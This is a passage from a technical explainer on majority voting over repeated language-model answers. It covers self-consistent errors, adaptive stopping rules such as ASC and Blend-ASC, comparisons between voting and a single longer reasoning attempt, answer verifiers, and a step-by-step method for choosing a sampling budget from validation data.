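In every row, the formula overestimates the chance that the leading answer is right. For the borderline model, an 8–6 split almost never happens on an easy question. It therefore indicates a hard question, where the wrong answer is more common, so the leading answer is more likely to be wrong than right. For the clear-cut model, unanimous votes are the unreliable ones. On its hard questions the wrong answer has probability 0.8, so an answer that gets all 14 votes is wrong about one time in seven.

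### Errors that every attempt repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each question that a model answered wrongly with greedy decoding, sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, and called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. More votes can't remove self-consistent errors, and a larger model may not either.

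Tan and colleagues also tested ways to detect errors without an answer key. One method samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored it by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which was nearly inevitable because the researchers selected those errors for having no variation. A second model was more useful. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

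Partial agreement is also weak evidence of correctness on hard multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 attempts per question. Ding measured the rank correlation between the share of attempts that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct. The correlation would be 1 if more agreement always went with correctness. It was between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, and between 0.31 and 0.59 on the AIME mathematics competition. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts are less likely to match.

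The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mid-sized version. At least 80% of its attempts agreed in 77% of the GPQA-Diamond results, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 28% for the mid-sized model with a prompt to reason step by step. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the mid-sized model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

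The 48% figure may be somewhat too high. Some questions appear to have a wrong answer key, and each participant wrote their own prompts. Nobody recorded which version of each model the course used, but Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, and both models were right 48% of the time. These results make it less surprising that Bahuguna could not use agreement to choose which questions to vote on.

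### Stopping once the leader is safe

Agreement is much better at showing that more votes won't change the answer. Adaptive sampling uses it for that purpose:

1. Make a few attempts and count the votes for the two most common answers.
2. Estimate the chance that the answer in second place is really the one the model gives more often.
3. If that chance is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, stop and return the leading answer.
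4. Otherwise, make another attempt and return to step 2, up to a maximum number of attempts.

With two possible answers and a known probability p₁ for the modal one, the estimate in step 2 comes from the lead formula. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the resulting rule, where δ is the allowed chance of error. Stop when the lead reaches

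$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{\ln\big(p_1/(1-p_1)\big)}\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For p₁ = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 3.48, so the program stops at a lead of four. The next table uses that lead for questions with different values of p₁, with results from the standard formulas for a random walk that ends at +4 or −4.

| Probability of the modal answer | Average number of attempts | Chance of returning the modal answer |
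|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 9.3 | 96.7% |
| 0.55 | 15.2 | 69.1% |

For p₁ = 0.7, a fixed vote would need 19 attempts to be as reliable, about twice as many. Voting stops early on questions with one dominant answer, so a program with a fixed total budget can use the saved attempts on closer questions. The table's figures are the same whether the modal answer is right or wrong. If a wrong answer has probability 0.7, the program returns it 96.7% of the time, after the same average of 9.3 attempts.

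Nobody knows p₁ in advance. An early method from 2023, Adaptive Self-Consistency (ASC), starts by treating every split between the top two answers as equally likely. After four matching attempts, it calculates a 1/32 (about 3%) chance that another answer is really more common, and stops if the limit is 5%. After an 8–6 split, that chance is 30%, so it continues.

Feng and colleagues built Blend-ASC for a whole set of questions with a fixed total budget, so the user doesn't have to choose a limit. Before each attempt, it ranks the questions in two ways, by ASC's confidence and by a stricter statistical test. The stricter test is provably efficient when the allowed error is very small, but it wastes attempts early on. Blend-ASC combines the two rankings and gives the next attempt to the question whose leading answer is least secure. The blend starts with ASC alone and shifts steadily to the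 stricter test as the budget runs out. Blend-ASC also stops sampling any question that has had more than 16 times the average number of attempts.

Feng and colleagues measured how many attempts per question each method needed to match a vote over 64. At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC needed 6 to 26 across six combinations of model and benchmark, cutting the number of attempts by an average factor of 6.8. ASC alone, modified to work with a fixed budget, cut it by a factor of 5.9, so most of the benefit comes from adjusting the number of attempts to each question. At a temperature of 1.0, where answers vary more, Blend-ASC's average reduction fell to a factor of 3.1. For Llama-3.2-3B on GPQA-Diamond, it needed 49 attempts to match the vote over 64.

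These tests included only questions whose modal answer was correct. A real benchmark also contains questions where a wrong answer narrowly leads, and Blend-ASC would use extra attempts to confirm it. The 6.8-fold saving is therefore for finding the modal answer, and the saving at a given accuracy on a full benchmark could be different.

Huang and colleagues (ICML 2026) use the model's answers to earlier questions to decide when to stop. From these they can estimate, for instance, that the top answer typically gets half of the votes and the next one a fifth, but not which answer will be on top for a new question. After each attempt, their program calculates the probability that the current leader is the answer the model would give most often, and it stops when that probability is high enough. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because it has to consider every way of matching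 the observed answers to the expected shares. They prove that if the shares are known, counting only the top two answers and grouping the rest needs no more attempts than the exact calculation in the limit of very small error.

In a simulation with eight possible answers, the method set to 99% confidence found the modal answer 99.2% of the time and averaged 18 attempts. ASC set to 95% found it 99.5% of the time and averaged 25. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues learned the typical shares from 70% of the questions and tested on the rest. At the 99% setting, the method used 23% to 32% fewer attempts than ASC for Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1-405B, with accuracy within 0.7 points of ASC's.

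At the 95% setting, the method stopped after a single attempt for Qwen and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy was 86.3% and 85.5%, compared with 87.2% and 86.0% for ASC with about five attempts. On questions like these, voting added less than a percentage point. Huang and colleagues leave open what to do when the most common answer is wrong.

A much simpler rule can save nearly as much. Li and Long stopped when one answer was three votes ahead or after nine attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K's word problems, this rule was as accurate as a vote over 17 attempts and used 21% as many tokens. Ding found that stopping at a consensus used 60% fewer attempts than always making 50, with the same error rate.

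Moving attempts to questions with close votes has helped less than stopping early on the others. Li and Long used three attempts to estimate how close each question was, then divided the remaining budget accordingly. With a target of nine attempts per question, this method made 42 errors on 659 problems, compared with 44 for an even split. With a target of five, it did worse than an even split, with an error rate of 8.0% instead of 7.0%, because the first three attempts had used most of the budget. *PETS*, another ICML 2026 paper, also divides the budget after a warm-up stage, and has a version for questions that arrive one at a time.

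### One longer attempt instead

The same tokens could instead go to one attempt that reasons for longer. In their October 2026 model, Anchan and Sen compare a majority vote over N attempts of b tokens each with a single attempt of N × b tokens. Both error rates fall toward a floor as N grows. For the single attempt, the floor is the error that remains after unlimited thinking. For the vote, it is the share of questions with q below one half, plus half the share with q exactly one half. With a large enough budget, the option with the lower floor has the lower error rate.

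In one of their examples, a basic-length attempt is wrong 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking reduces this to 8%. Under the common-shock model, adding attempts lowers the vote's error rate toward the error rate of one attempt multiplied by the correlation ρ. With enough attempts, voting is therefore more accurate than unlimited thinking if ρ is below 0.08/0.161, or about 0.5, and less accurate if ρ is above that.

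The common-shock model is only one possibility, so Anchan and Sen also give a limit that holds for any pattern of question difficulty. If ε is the error rate of one attempt and is below one half, the failure rate varies between questions with variance ρε(1−ε). A standard inequality then limits how many questions can have a failure rate above one half:

$$\text{floor}\le\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)^2}$$

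In the ledger example, with ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, the error rate of a majority vote has a limit of 3.1%. If unlimited thinking would still leave the error above 3.1%, a large enough vote is certain to be more accurate.

At higher correlations the limit is too loose to help. In Liu's measurements, Qwen3-14B was wrong about 8.8% of the time on the first two attempts at each GSM8K problem, and its errors had a correlation of 0.71. The limit is then 25%, far above the error rate of one attempt. The common-shock estimate is 6.2%, and an actual majority vote over nine attempts was wrong 7.3% of the time. If that estimate is about right, a longer attempt would have to remove only about 30% of the errors to beat any number of votes.

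Anchan and Sen prove the comparison within their model but did not test it on a language model. The closest evidence is Althoubi's experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. On MATH-500, a vote over eight attempts with reasoning off was right 89.4% of the time, while one attempt with reasoning on was right 94.8% of the time. Althoubi did not match the number of tokens the two methods used, but the result suggests turning on a model's reasoning mode before adding repeated attempts. Repeated attempts can run in parallel, though, so with enough hardware they take about as long as one.

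### Checking the answers instead of counting them

A verifier can choose a correct answer that lost the vote. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) collected 99 answers from Llama 3.1-8B on who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King got 47 votes and Dean Koontz, the correct answer, got 42. More votes would probably have made King's win more certain, but anyone who looked up the two names would have chosen Koontz.

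A perfect verifier could raise accuracy from the vote's level to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In Li and Long's MATH-500 test, the correct answer was outvoted on 6.6% of problems and tied for first on another 1% to 2%, so a perfect verifier would have added about 7 or 8 points to a vote over nine attempts. It could not have helped on the 21% to 22% of problems where the correct answer never appeared.

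An imperfect verifier can be less accurate than a majority vote. Suppose a verifier picks the correct answer 80% of the time when it is among the nine attempts, and all wrong attempts at a question give the same answer. For the borderline model, pass@9 is 99.8%, so the verifier is right 79.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the vote. For the clear-cut model, pass@9 is 97.3% and the verifier is right 77.9% of the time, slightly below the vote's 79.5%. Verification helps most when many questions have a success probability somewhat below one half, because the correct answer then appears often but is usually outvoted.

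Marina and colleagues trained a small ranking program to choose among the answers. It uses five features, including how close an answer's vote count is to the leader's, how long the answer is, and how similar it is in meaning to the others. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, the ranker was more accurate with 18 attempts than a plain vote with 99. With 99 attempts each, it beat the vote by roughly two to three points on PopQA, HotpotQA and MATH-500. It still fell far short of perfect selection, and it needs labelled training questions of the right kind. It averaged 49.9% on MATH-500 when trained on HotpotQA, compared with 59.8% when trained on math problems.

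Such features are a weak substitute for checking the work. In Althoubi's tests, none of the 280 combinations of confidence weights, models and benchmarks significantly beat a plain vote. Ma and Zhang corrected answers without introducing new errors by having the model write and run programs. Where a computer can check an answer, as with code that has tests, it makes sense to spend more of the budget on varied attempts and use the check to choose among them.

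### Choosing a budget

The most useful thing to pay for first is a second attempt on a set of questions with known answers.

1. Choose validation questions similar to the ones the system will face. Make two fresh attempts at each, with response caching off, and count the questions with both right, exactly one right and both wrong.
2. Halve the share with exactly one right. Three votes can't raise or lower accuracy by more than this. If the figure is too small to matter, use a single attempt and consider making it longer.
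3. If questions with exactly one right attempt are more than twice as common as those with both wrong, three votes will help, apart from sampling error.
4. If neither condition settles the matter, make as many attempts at the validation questions as the system could afford, perhaps nine. Calculate the accuracy of each smaller vote and the share of questions on which the correct answer appears at least once. Choose the smallest vote after which accuracy stops rising noticeably. If the correct answer often appears but loses, try a verifier.
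5. When the system is running, stop as soon as one answer has a lead of about three votes, and use the size chosen in step 4 as the maximum.

Liu's counts show how the rules in steps 2 and 3 work out in three real cases.

| Model and task | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Most that three votes can change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, question–answer matching | 0.6% | 15.5% | 0.3 points | Use one attempt |
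| Llama 3.1-8B, duplicate questions, temperature 2.0 | 37.6% | 15.7% | 18.8 points | Vote, if one attempt at a lower temperature isn't better |
| Qwen3-14B, grade-school math | 4.6% | 6.5% | 2.3 points | Test more attempts |

In the Qwen3-14B case, the nine attempts were right 91.9% of the time on average, slightly more often than the first two (91.2%), and a vote over all nine was right 92.7% of the time. Whether the vote's 0.8-point gain over the average attempt is worth up to nine times the cost depends on how serious an error is.

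The chosen budget then needs testing on new questions, because when many settings are compared on one validation set, the best score is partly luck. Li and Long repeatedly picked the best of 25 settings for gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, using 150 questions each time. In 22.5% of the trials, the chosen setting's true error rate was above its standard 95% upper limit, over four times as often as it should have been.

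Comparing two budgets on the same questions takes far fewer labels than measuring each one separately, because differences in difficulty cancel out. With Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Long needed 935 GSM8K questions to establish that nine votes beat one. Waiting until the error limits for one and nine votes no longer overlapped would have taken about 21,000. On MATH-500, where voting helped more, 397 questions were enough.
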